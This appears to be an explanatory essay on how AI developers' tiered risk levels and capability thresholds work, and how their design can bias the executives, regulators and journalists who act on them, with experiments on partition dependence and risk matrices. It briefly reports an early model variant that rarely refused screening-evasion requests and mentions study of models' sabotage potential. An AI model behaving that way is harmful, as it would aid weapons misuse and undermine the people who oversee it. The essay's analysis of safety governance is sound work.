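# How tiered AI risk levels and capability thresholds bias the people who act on them

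## How AI risk levels work and who acts on them

Companies that train the most capable AI models sort them into levels by how dangerous their abilities could be. For example, a company puts a model that can help a beginner make a known biological weapon at a higher level than one that can't, and must take more precautions with it. The dividing point between two levels is called a threshold. A rule that requires a certain action when a model crosses a threshold is called a trigger.

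AI risk levels appear in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards they require. An evaluation report, such as a system card or a risk report, gives one model's test results and the developer's conclusions from them. Executives, officials and reporters then act on those conclusions, often knowing little more than the name of the level. Psychologists have long known that people's judgments can shift depending on how someone else has divided and labelled a scale. If the same happens with AI risk levels, it could affect major decisions about whether to release a model or stop training it.

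### From test scores to a release

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is an example of how a model gets its risk level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure, which covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, it defines what a model must be able to do to count as "High" or "Critical". Before release, every covered model goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a level. Slower work can follow, such as laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to draw out the capability, and assessments by outside testers.

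SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was one of the outside testers. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its testers got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before release. They found mixed changes in biological capability compared with earlier models, but no distinct step up. Their most consequential finding was that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test.

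OpenAI staff compile a model's test scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, so the scores alone do not determine the risk level.

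The judgment is hard because the tests are better at excluding a capability than at proving one. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may draw out more. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. A two-level scheme has no name for a model whose capability has been neither ruled out nor shown. OpenAI has at times treated such a model as over the threshold as a precaution, so the same label can rest on a demonstrated capability or on a failure to exclude one. OpenAI made both stages public for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and *Path to Astra*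 (2026) announced on 1 September that the company now believed the model met it.

OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Under the framework, staff next write a Safeguards Report that describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

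The refusal problem that SecureBio found belongs to this second half of the process. OpenAI's levels measure capability, and the repair changed only which requests the model refused, so it could not have moved the model out of High, however much it reduced the danger.

### The schemes in force in late 2026

OpenAI's levels cover only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability is High if it significantly increases existing routes to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, while a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them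 during development. Under the framework's table of safeguards, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

The duties that come with a "High" rating depend on the risk category. For biology, High requires security controls and safeguards against misuse. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving in large-scale internal use. For AI self-improvement, High means roughly that the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and the table lists only security controls.

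This version of the framework dates from April 2025 and is due to be replaced. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has since moved towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of a particular system, but they are still an aspiration in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The November determinations for GPT-6.2 used High and Critical as before.

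OpenAI also has a second scheme, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal obligations. This framework has Tiers 1 to 3 for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. For cyber and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the older scheme's definitions of High and Critical. Tier 1 covers models that the older scheme doesn't label. The framework also sets a far lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI thus describes nearly the same capabilities on one scale with two named levels and on another with three.

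Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The levels differ by domain, and reaching one leads to a review of the safety case before external launch. Google DeepMind (2025) made the definitions more precise to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. On 17 April 2026, the company also added tracked capability levels in certain domains.

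Anthropic has moved away from numbered risk levels. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, in which more dangerous capabilities required stronger protections. In March 2025 the company split its threshold for AI research and development into two. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, two weeks after acknowledging that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one of the thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the models Anthropic has deployed. It keeps individual thresholds, including one for new chemical and biological weapons and one for AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The old levels remain mainly in the name ASL-3, which Anthropic gave to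 one security standard and one standard for deployment safeguards.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable outcomes. The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones.

| Scheme | Levels | Labels | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Two, plus an unnamed class below | High, Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
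| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three for each of three risks | Tiers 1, 2, 3 | No separate action for each tier; safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Varies by domain | Critical and tracked capability levels | Critical: review of a safety case before external launch |
| Anthropic | Thresholds without a general ladder | Named by capability | Regular Risk Reports covering all deployed models |
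| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Three | Green, yellow, red | Green: routine deployment with monitoring. Yellow: stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. Red: suspend development or deployment |

### What the law asks for

Of the three main legal texts, only the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice prescribes levels. The Code is a voluntary route to compliance with the EU AI Act, and developers that sign it commit to defining tiers for the systemic risks they identify. The tiers must be measurable, refer to model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so the scale always has an empty tier at the top, however capable models become. OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyber offence is worded almost the same as its Critical threshold, which Astra models already meet, so on that wording the company would need a Tier 4.

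California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It allows thresholds with several tiers but does not require them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and leaves the number of levels to them. Developers therefore mostly decide how many levels there are, what to call them and where the lines fall, and these choices may sway readers even if the developers don't intend it.

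### Who reads a level, and for what

An internal safety committee decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards to recommend, and executives decide whether to accept the recommendation. Boards decide whether to step in. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect directors, does some of this oversight. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer. Regulators decide whether a developer has kept to its published framework and whether to demand more. Legislators decide which capabilities deserve a rule and where to set the threshold, and journalists decide what goes into the headline.

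These people receive different information. OpenAI's committee receives the full Capabilities Report, its leadership receives a recommendation as well, and the public receives an account that the company may redact or summarise. A headline has room for only one or two labels, as in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 release. Governments can also be told early. After OpenAI's August statement, a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had told the administration of its plan to delay the release. The label probably matters most to readers who have little else to go on, although an expert with the whole report may rely on it too. Mowshowitz, reviewing the GPT-6.2 card, doubted that the models deserved Critical for biology,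 but would have worried more about the question had they not already been Critical for cybersecurity. That is reasonable, since a Critical label in one area already brings stricter controls on the model, but one label still changed how much attention another question got.

A risk level can describe a model, trigger an action, and inform outsiders. A scheme that suits one of these purposes may work poorly for another.

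OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 version dropped Low and Medium because, as OpenAI explained, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the remaining two as clear thresholds that map to specific commitments. If levels are meant to trigger action, it makes sense to drop those that change nobody's duties. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objected that Low and Medium had helped people think about how capable different models were, on a scale from no danger to a model nobody should train further. This objection also has merit, because it treats the levels as descriptions of models rather than as triggers.

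A developer can also publish information about a model's risks when no threshold requires it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, beyond which its policy required a written case on the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because the determination was more subjective than it would have liked and it did not want to rely on that alone.

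A label is most likely to lose its definition when it is used to inform outsiders. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government ran the headline "OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk" (Coulton, 2025). In OpenAI's framework, "High" describes a model's capability. Risk also depends on safeguards, and OpenAI's rule is to release a High model only after it has judged the associated risk sufficiently minimised. The word "High" makes it easy to misread the scale as a rating of the danger that remains after release.

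### Four effects on judgment

A better glossary could fix misread definitions, but four other effects could influence even readers who fully understand the definitions. The AI examples below illustrate where each effect could arise and are not evidence that it has.

Partition dependence is the tendency of people's probability judgments and allocations to change with how the possibilities are divided into classes. Suppose someone knows nothing about a forthcoming model and starts from the ignorance prior, the assumption that every listed class is equally likely. Using OpenAI's 2023 list of Low, Medium, High and Critical, they would put the chance that the model will be High or above at one half, but at two thirds if Low and Medium were merged into a single "below High" class.

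The compromise effect is people's tendency to favour an option more when it lies between two others than when it is an extreme. An executive team might be undecided between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it only to vetted testers. If someone adds a third option, halting development, the vetted release becomes the middle option, and the team may favour it more without having learned anything new about the model.

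Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number or label on a later estimate. In the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the section with the overall determination comes before the sections with the test results, and the headings over those results name the level at issue, as in "Evaluations used to assess Critical biological capabilities". Someone who reads the card in order learns the determination before seeing the scores, and might find the scores more or less alarming than if they had seen them first.

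People show the boundary effect when they treat a difference that crosses a threshold as larger than an equal difference within one level. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol is not, which EconoTimes described as "separating the models" in the company's safety assessment. Readers can't tell from the labels alone whether the two models are far apart or just on either side of the threshold. A reader who assumes the gap is wide, but dismisses a gap of the same size between two models below High, is showing the boundary effect.

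## What sorting into levels loses, and when reacting to a level is rational

Invented numbers make it easier to picture the gap that the labels hide between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Suppose a developer could estimate the yearly risk that each of its models would cause a catastrophe, and had set thresholds at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Models A, B and C have risks of 0.09%, 0.11% and 0.9%.

| Model | Yearly risk | Level | Best guess from the level alone |
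|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09% | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 0.03% |
| B | 0.11% | 0.1% to 1% | About 0.3% |
| C | 0.9% | 0.1% to 1% | About 0.3% |

A and B carry nearly the same risk but fall in different levels. B and C share a level, although C is eight times riskier than B and the gap between them is about 40 times the gap between A and B.

The last column shows the risks a sensible reader might assume from the thresholds alone. Each threshold is ten times the one before, so the reader guesses the middle of the level in terms of ratios, about three times the bottom and a third of the top. This reader would think that B is ten times as risky as A, when it is 1.2 times as risky, and that B and C are equally risky. Both beliefs are wrong even though the reader's reasoning is sound.

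Medical researchers lose information in the same way when they sort people into groups, for example by exposure to a pollutant. Turner, Dobson and Pocock (2010), in *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, surveyed 58 papers and found that 50 had sorted their main risk factor, mostly into three to five groups. The choice of groups can change the finding. In one of the papers, Matsunaga and colleagues looked for a link between formaldehyde in the air and allergic disorders such as eczema. With four exposure groups, the trend was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When they used the same data to compare the most exposed tenth of people with everyone else, the most exposed had 2.25 times the odds of disease, and the result was narrowly significant. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline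 for cancer research, the loss is greatest with only two groups. Anyone who learns only whether an AI model has crossed a threshold has just two groups to go on.

### Measurement error near a threshold

Developers can't observe a model's true risk or capability directly. They have test scores, which scatter around the true value, so a model close to a threshold can land on the wrong side by chance. Suppose the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the true value. The probability that a model scores below the threshold is then

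P(score below T) = Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where T is the threshold, μ is the model's true value, σ is the standard error of the score, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For a model half a standard error above the threshold, the term in brackets is −0.5, and Φ(−0.5) is about 0.31. Tests would therefore put this model in the lower level about 31% of the time. The chance falls to 16% at one standard error above the threshold and to 2% at two.

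If the standard error in the example were 0.02 percentage points, A and B would each be half a standard error from the 0.1% threshold, on opposite sides. If their errors were independent, both would be placed in the correct level in slightly under half of all rounds of testing. In about one round in ten they would swap levels, with A measured above the threshold and B below it, while C would almost never change level.

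Engineers have long dealt with this problem. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to checking whether products meet a limit, uses the same kind of formula in the other direction, from a measured value to the probability that the true value is acceptable. When a measurement is very close to the limit, either decision can have up to a 50% chance of being wrong. The guide's remedy is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the value at which an inspector acts. If inspectors accept only items that clear the limit by two standard errors, at most 2.3% of the items measured right at the edge of acceptance will be bad. A guard band can also protect people from being wrongly penalised. If a radar gun has a 2% uncertainty and the speed limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure of an offence should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. Either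 kind of margin makes one error rarer and the opposite error more common.

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule that out. This adds a guard band on the side of caution, which is reasonable when a missed danger does far more harm than a needless safeguard. But readers who don't know which labels are precautionary should assume that labelled models are less capable, on average, than they would be if the developer labelled only demonstrated capabilities.

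The formula probably makes AI testing look more accurate than it is. It assumes that scores are as likely to be too high as too low, whereas OpenAI treats a round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If tests understated capability by one standard error, the model in the first calculation would land in the lower level 69% of the time instead of 31%. OpenAI's holistic findings also have no single standard error to put into the formula.

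### Levels built from likelihood and impact

When levels divide a single scale and measurement is exact, no model in a higher level is less risky than one in a lower level. This can fail when levels combine two quantities. The usual example is a risk matrix, a grid that sorts hazards by likelihood and impact and gives each cell a level such as Low, Medium or High. Armies, hospitals and construction firms all use risk matrices.

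*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or place a smaller risk in a higher level than a larger one. Different users can also give the same risk opposite ratings. When more likely hazards tend to have less impact, choosing by the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

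*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out Cox's construction. In a numerical example, a grid has two rows and two columns, with likelihood and impact each running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. Hazards low on both are rated Low, hazards high on both are rated High, and those in the other two cells are rated Medium. The true risk is likelihood multiplied by impact.

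Now suppose that worse hazards are rarer, so that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus impact. A hazard with an impact of 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.65, which makes it Medium, with a risk of 0.065. A hazard with an impact of 0.35 has a likelihood of 0.4, which makes it Low, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large. The levels put every other pair of Low and Medium hazards in the wrong order too, because every Low hazard has a risk of at least 0.125 and every Medium hazard has less. Dealing with the Medium hazards first is therefore worse than choosing at random.

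A better grid can reduce such errors but not remove them. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why. Hazards of equal risk lie along a downward curve, since a lower likelihood can offset a higher impact, but the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. The curve cuts across cells, so equal risks get different ratings.

Cox showed that if a designer wants every hazard in the top level to be riskier than every hazard in the bottom level, cells of those two levels can't share an edge, and the grid needs at least three levels. Cox also required that a small worsening not move a hazard straight from the bottom level to the top, and that equal risks get equal ratings at the two extremes as far as possible. Only one three-by-three grid meets all these conditions. Its top right cell is red (the top level), its left column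 and bottom row are green (the bottom level), and the rest is yellow (the middle level).

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), which is the situation that worried Cox. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, and the researchers found a wrong ranking only after adding hypothetical hazards to fill a gap in the data. They did confirm that the matrix loses detail, since its low level contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They advised people to keep using matrices, but to inform decisions rather than drive them.

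Defenders of matrices point to benefits that Cox's mathematics doesn't measure. Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix helps a group set priorities consistently and prompts discussion, which can be worth more than the rating. Talbot also notes that Cox recommended using matrices cautiously, not abandoning them, and that the example tables in Cox's paper defined likelihood and impact poorly. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposed logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the risk by a fixed amount, to separate hazards of very different sizes. These scales help, but each cell still covers a wide range of risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* shows that when each step is a factor of ten, the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100. The ministry recommends matrices for initial screening and warns against using them to check whether a system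 meets a numerical target.

These replies are fair for a workshop that has to assess 50 hazards, but weaker for a decision about one AI model, where the level itself may determine what happens next. Cox also noted that little rigorous research had checked whether matrices improve decisions. The experiments with matrix users discussed later bear on that question.

Readers can make a similar error with OpenAI's High and Critical levels, even though these are not a risk matrix, if they take them for ratings of the danger that remains after release. The Bloomberg Government headline made them sound like such ratings. More capable models need stronger safeguards, so the chance of misuse getting through should fall as capability rises. The rankings in Cox's example were wrong because two quantities also moved in opposite directions. These readers could therefore rank two models in the wrong order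 even if OpenAI had measured both perfectly.

### What counts as a bias

Someone who knows the levels of A and B, but not their risks, is right to expect a wide gap between the risks. If they know both risks and still treat the gap as wide, they are showing the boundary effect.

A reader can also learn from where a designer put the thresholds. An official who knows little about biological weapons might read a framework with thresholds from 0.01% to 1% a year and infer that specialists expect models to fall around that range. Economists have made a similar argument about shopping. In *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (1995), Birger Wernerfelt argued that shoppers who don't know which product would suit them, but know roughly how their needs compare with other people's, can use the range on sale to choose. Someone with average needs would sensibly pick the middle option.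 Emir Kamenica, in *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008), developed the idea for sellers who know more than their customers and choose their product lines accordingly. A preference for the middle option therefore does not by itself prove a bias.

How much a reader should infer from the thresholds depends on why the designer chose them. An empty top tier may only show that the developer followed the EU's Code of Practice, so it is weak evidence that anyone expects a model to reach that tier soon. Likewise, the designer may have chosen thresholds of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% because they are round numbers.

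Triggers give people another good reason to treat the two sides of a threshold differently. Suppose that crossing 0.1% obliges the developer to add safeguards that halve a model's risk. B's risk then falls to 0.055%, below A's 0.09%. A regulator should check B for those safeguards but needn't check A. An investor might expect B's release to take longer. Someone comparing the dangers after release should rate B as safer. All three are responding to the safeguards the developer must add, so they aren't overreacting to the original difference of 0.02 percentage points.

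A bias is a shift in judgment caused by features of the scale that carry no information. To test for one, a researcher would change only an arbitrary feature of the scale, for example by merging two levels that nobody uses or moving a threshold at random. The evidence about the model, the required actions and what the reader knows about the designer's reasons would stay the same. A reader without the bias would give the same estimate as before.

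This standard is hard for experiments to meet, because participants who don't know that the researcher picked the scale at random may reasonably assume that it means something. The evidence for a bias is strongest when participants know that the choice was arbitrary, or when they have the underlying numbers and the scale can't tell them anything more.

People can also be right to react to a level but react too strongly. Suppose that half of all models have a true value half a standard error above a threshold, and the other half have a true value the same distance below it. With the measurement error described earlier, a score above the threshold raises the chance that a model's true value is above it from 50% to 69%. That justifies becoming somewhat more worried, but not becoming certain that the model is above the threshold.

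### The case for fixed thresholds and the case for numbers

Levels lose a lot, and developers could replace them with published risk estimates. The main argument for keeping levels is that a threshold fixed in advance can commit a developer to act before it knows which of its products that action will hurt.

Statisticians have a similar reason for fixing cut-offs early. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, objected to a method that chose the cut-off from the data under analysis, and preferred rules that researchers could specify without looking at the data. With enough candidate cut-offs, a researcher can usually find one that makes the result look better. A developer that chose its threshold after seeing a model's scores could do the same, and would have a commercial incentive to do so.

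Fixed thresholds also let outsiders see when a developer weakens its standards. For this reason, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers should state the maximum risk they will accept. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since, but the argument doesn't depend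 on the scores.

A commitment made in advance is also harder to negotiate away. If a safety committee learns only that a model's risk is 0.11%, executives can argue that this is hardly more than last time, and they can say the same at 0.13% and 0.15%. A threshold at 0.1% ends the argument if everyone agrees on the measurement.

In practice, that proviso is a serious weakness. When a threshold is fixed, people bargain over whether the model has crossed it instead of what to do about the risk. The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the grid may, even unconsciously, choose estimates that put a risk in a lower level and attract less scrutiny from management. It also describes "accident splitting", in which analysts define one safety problem as several accidents, each with a lower apparent risk. AI developers also have reasons not to declare a threshold crossed, as their past decisions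 help to show.

The strongest supporters of numbers want to abandon risk matrices entirely. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems, including arithmetic on ranks and the neglect of uncertainty, and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, adds that a risk rating mixes a forecast with somebody's view of how much loss is tolerable. He illustrates this with a simulation of earthquake costs over 20 years. A decision-maker who regards costs above 20 units as a loss should conclude that the risk is significant, while one who sets that point above about 28 units should conclude from the same forecast that it is not. Both need the full forecast to apply their own standards, because a label already includes the standards of whoever assigned it.

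Wall also reports the usual defence of matrices, that numerical information is "scarce or nonexistent". This defence has some force for AI catastrophes, because there is no record of them comparable to the geological records and insurance data behind Wall's earthquake model. A figure such as 0.09% would rest largely on expert judgment, which Wall considers prone to anchoring and other errors. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a paper on coronary care, argues that when events are rare, a detailed statistical model may need more assumptions than the data can support, and a simple cut-off fixed in advance may be easier to reproduce and to use at the bedside. The cut-off loses detail, and the paper recommends admitting this openly so that people don't read too much into the scores.

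Scarce data is a good reason to publish a wide range instead of a precise figure, but not to publish only a label. If experts can't tell whether a risk is 0.05% or 0.5%, readers need to know that, and they can't learn it from the name of a level. The Ministry of Defence suggests adding error bars to a matrix to show this uncertainty.

Developers can fix a trigger in advance and still publish the estimate behind each decision. According to the REMARK guideline, doctors need categories to make decisions, but researchers don't need them for statistical analysis. For AI, the threshold would determine what the developer must do, and publishing the estimate with its uncertainty would let others judge how close it was to the threshold. Stelling and colleagues similarly want limits on both the probability and the severity of harm, with measurable thresholds that tie those limits to safeguards. All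 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

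## Experiments on how the number of levels shifts probability judgments

Researchers have tested partition dependence with questions about subjects other than AI, such as the weather and job offers. People's estimates often drift towards giving every class on a list an equal share, and a simple formula describes this:

judged probability = λ × evidence-based probability + (1 − λ) × share of the listed classes

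The judged probability is a weighted average of the evidence-based probability, which the person would give from the evidence alone, and the ignorance prior, which is the number of classes that make up the event divided by the number on the list. The weight on the evidence-based probability, λ (lambda), is 0 for someone who ignores the evidence and 1 for someone who ignores the list. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a model of this form and reports experiments that support it.

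Suppose the evidence gives the next AI model a 10% chance of passing a threshold, and a forecaster has a λ of 0.7. If the scale has one level on each side of the threshold, the forecaster's judgment is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. If the designer splits the upper side into three levels, three of the four levels are above the threshold, and the judgment rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 75%, or 29.5%. Splitting the lower side into three instead would lower the judgment to 14.5%.

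The extra 7.5 points come entirely from the list, and would be the same if the evidence-based probability were 60%. They matter more for unlikely events, where they can be larger than the true probability. For very likely events, the pull towards equal shares makes estimates too low. With two levels, for example, an evidence-based 90% becomes 78%. The forecaster's probabilities for all the levels still add up to 100%, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem.

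The formula is a simplification, because a fixed λ of 0.7 implies that someone facing two classes would never judge any event less than 15% likely, even one they knew to be impossible. People presumably give more weight to evidence that clear.

### Two wordings of the same question

Fox and Rottenstreich, in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), tested the effect by changing only the wording of a question. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which brings two outcomes to mind, yes and no, and makes the equal share 1/2. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of that week would be Sunday, which brings seven days to mind and makes the equal share 1/7.

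In the first study, 94 people answered three such questions, about the weather, a women's lacrosse league and share prices. Of those who saw the which-one wording, 49% gave the equal share for that wording as their answer, compared with 19% of those who saw the other wording.

To check whether the which-one wording simply makes people give lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday. For this question, the which-one wording has the higher equal share, 5/7, and it also produced the higher average answer, 72% compared with 61% for the yes-or-no wording.

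The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. In another study, 73 people read extracts from a recommendation letter for a job applicant, K.T., and estimated the chance that the company would offer K.T. a job. The median answer was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the which-one wording.

These experiments come close to the standard for showing a bias, because it's hard to see what anyone could learn about Sunday's weather from the order of the words, but they were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated them with 603 Americans recruited online. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. They randomly assigned each person to one wording and used it for all of that person's questions.

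| Event | Average answer, yes-or-no wording | Average answer, which-one wording | Equal shares | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% | 27% | 1/2 and 1/7 | 0.85 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse scoring title | 28% | 25% | 1/2 and 1/7 | 0.92 |
| IBM's share price rises most out of 30 | 20% | 18% | 1/2 and 1/30 | 0.96 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 57% | 67% | 1/2 and 5/7 | 0.53 |
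| K.T. gets a job offer | 60% | 48% | 1/2 and 1/10 | 0.69 |

All five averages moved in the predicted direction. The difference was statistically significant in Ding and Feldman's main test for every question except the one about IBM. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original studies, and only the effect for the job question was similar in size.

The last column solves the formula for λ. If both groups have the same evidence, the gap between their averages should equal (1 − λ) times the gap between the two equal shares. The resulting values are rough because they assume that the wording completely determines which classes people have in mind. With these values, splitting the upper side of the AI scale into three would raise the forecaster's judgment by 1 point (using the IBM question) to 12 points (using the weekday question), instead of 7.5.

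The top of that range is probably too high for AI. Days of the week are natural units and about equally likely to be the warmest, so five days out of seven is a good reason to answer 71%, and the which-one wording may only have reminded people to count. AI risk levels aren't natural or equally likely units, and people may realise that having its own row in a table doesn't make "Critical" as likely as "High".

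Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) suggests that this wouldn't protect them completely. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the bias for continuous variables as well as separate events. With a continuous variable, such as price or temperature, somebody has to choose where each class begins and ends. AI capability is more like these variables than like days of the week.

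Ding and Feldman describe their replication as "mostly successful", while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records it as "mixed". Ding and Feldman's plan required at least three of the four studies to succeed, and three did. But they decided only after the analysis that two successful questions out of three were enough for one of those studies, the one that included the IBM question, to count as a success. The table supports either description, since the effect is convincing for some questions and close to zero for others.

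### What a list leaves out

Frameworks also determine which risks are listed. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the effect of incomplete lists using fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. Three groups of college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 such failures each one caused. One group saw six named causes and a seventh category, "All Other Problems". The other two groups each saw only three of the named causes and the "other" category. The instructions warned every group that the named causes probably didn't cover everything.

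Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" and 39% to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. "Other" should therefore have risen to 46.8% for students whose tree lacked those three causes. It only doubled, to about 16%, and these students attributed most of the rest to the causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

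According to *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, people judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail had only small effects, which suggests that the number of branches mattered more than how fully the tree described them.

The students probably also failed to think of causes that weren't in front of them, because a pull towards equal shares can't explain the whole result. Deleting three branches cut the equal share of everything outside the three remaining named causes from four sevenths to one quarter, a fall of 32 points. The students' estimates fell by about 31 points, so equal shares could explain the whole fall only if the students ignored the evidence almost completely. In that case they would have put about 25% under "other", but they put only 16% there.

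Participants may also have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes, even though the instructions mentioned gaps. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested this explanation by changing how credible the cover story was. They also tested whether listed causes come to mind more easily, and whether people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. Fox and Clemen concluded that ease of recall, unclear categories and people's guesses about what the experimenter wanted could not fully account for partition dependence.

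If the fault-tree result carries over to AI, a board that reads about biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in every report may underestimate other dangers. Adding a line for "other risks" might not help much, since the students in the fault-tree experiment had a similar line and still underestimated the causes left off the tree.

### From estimates to decisions

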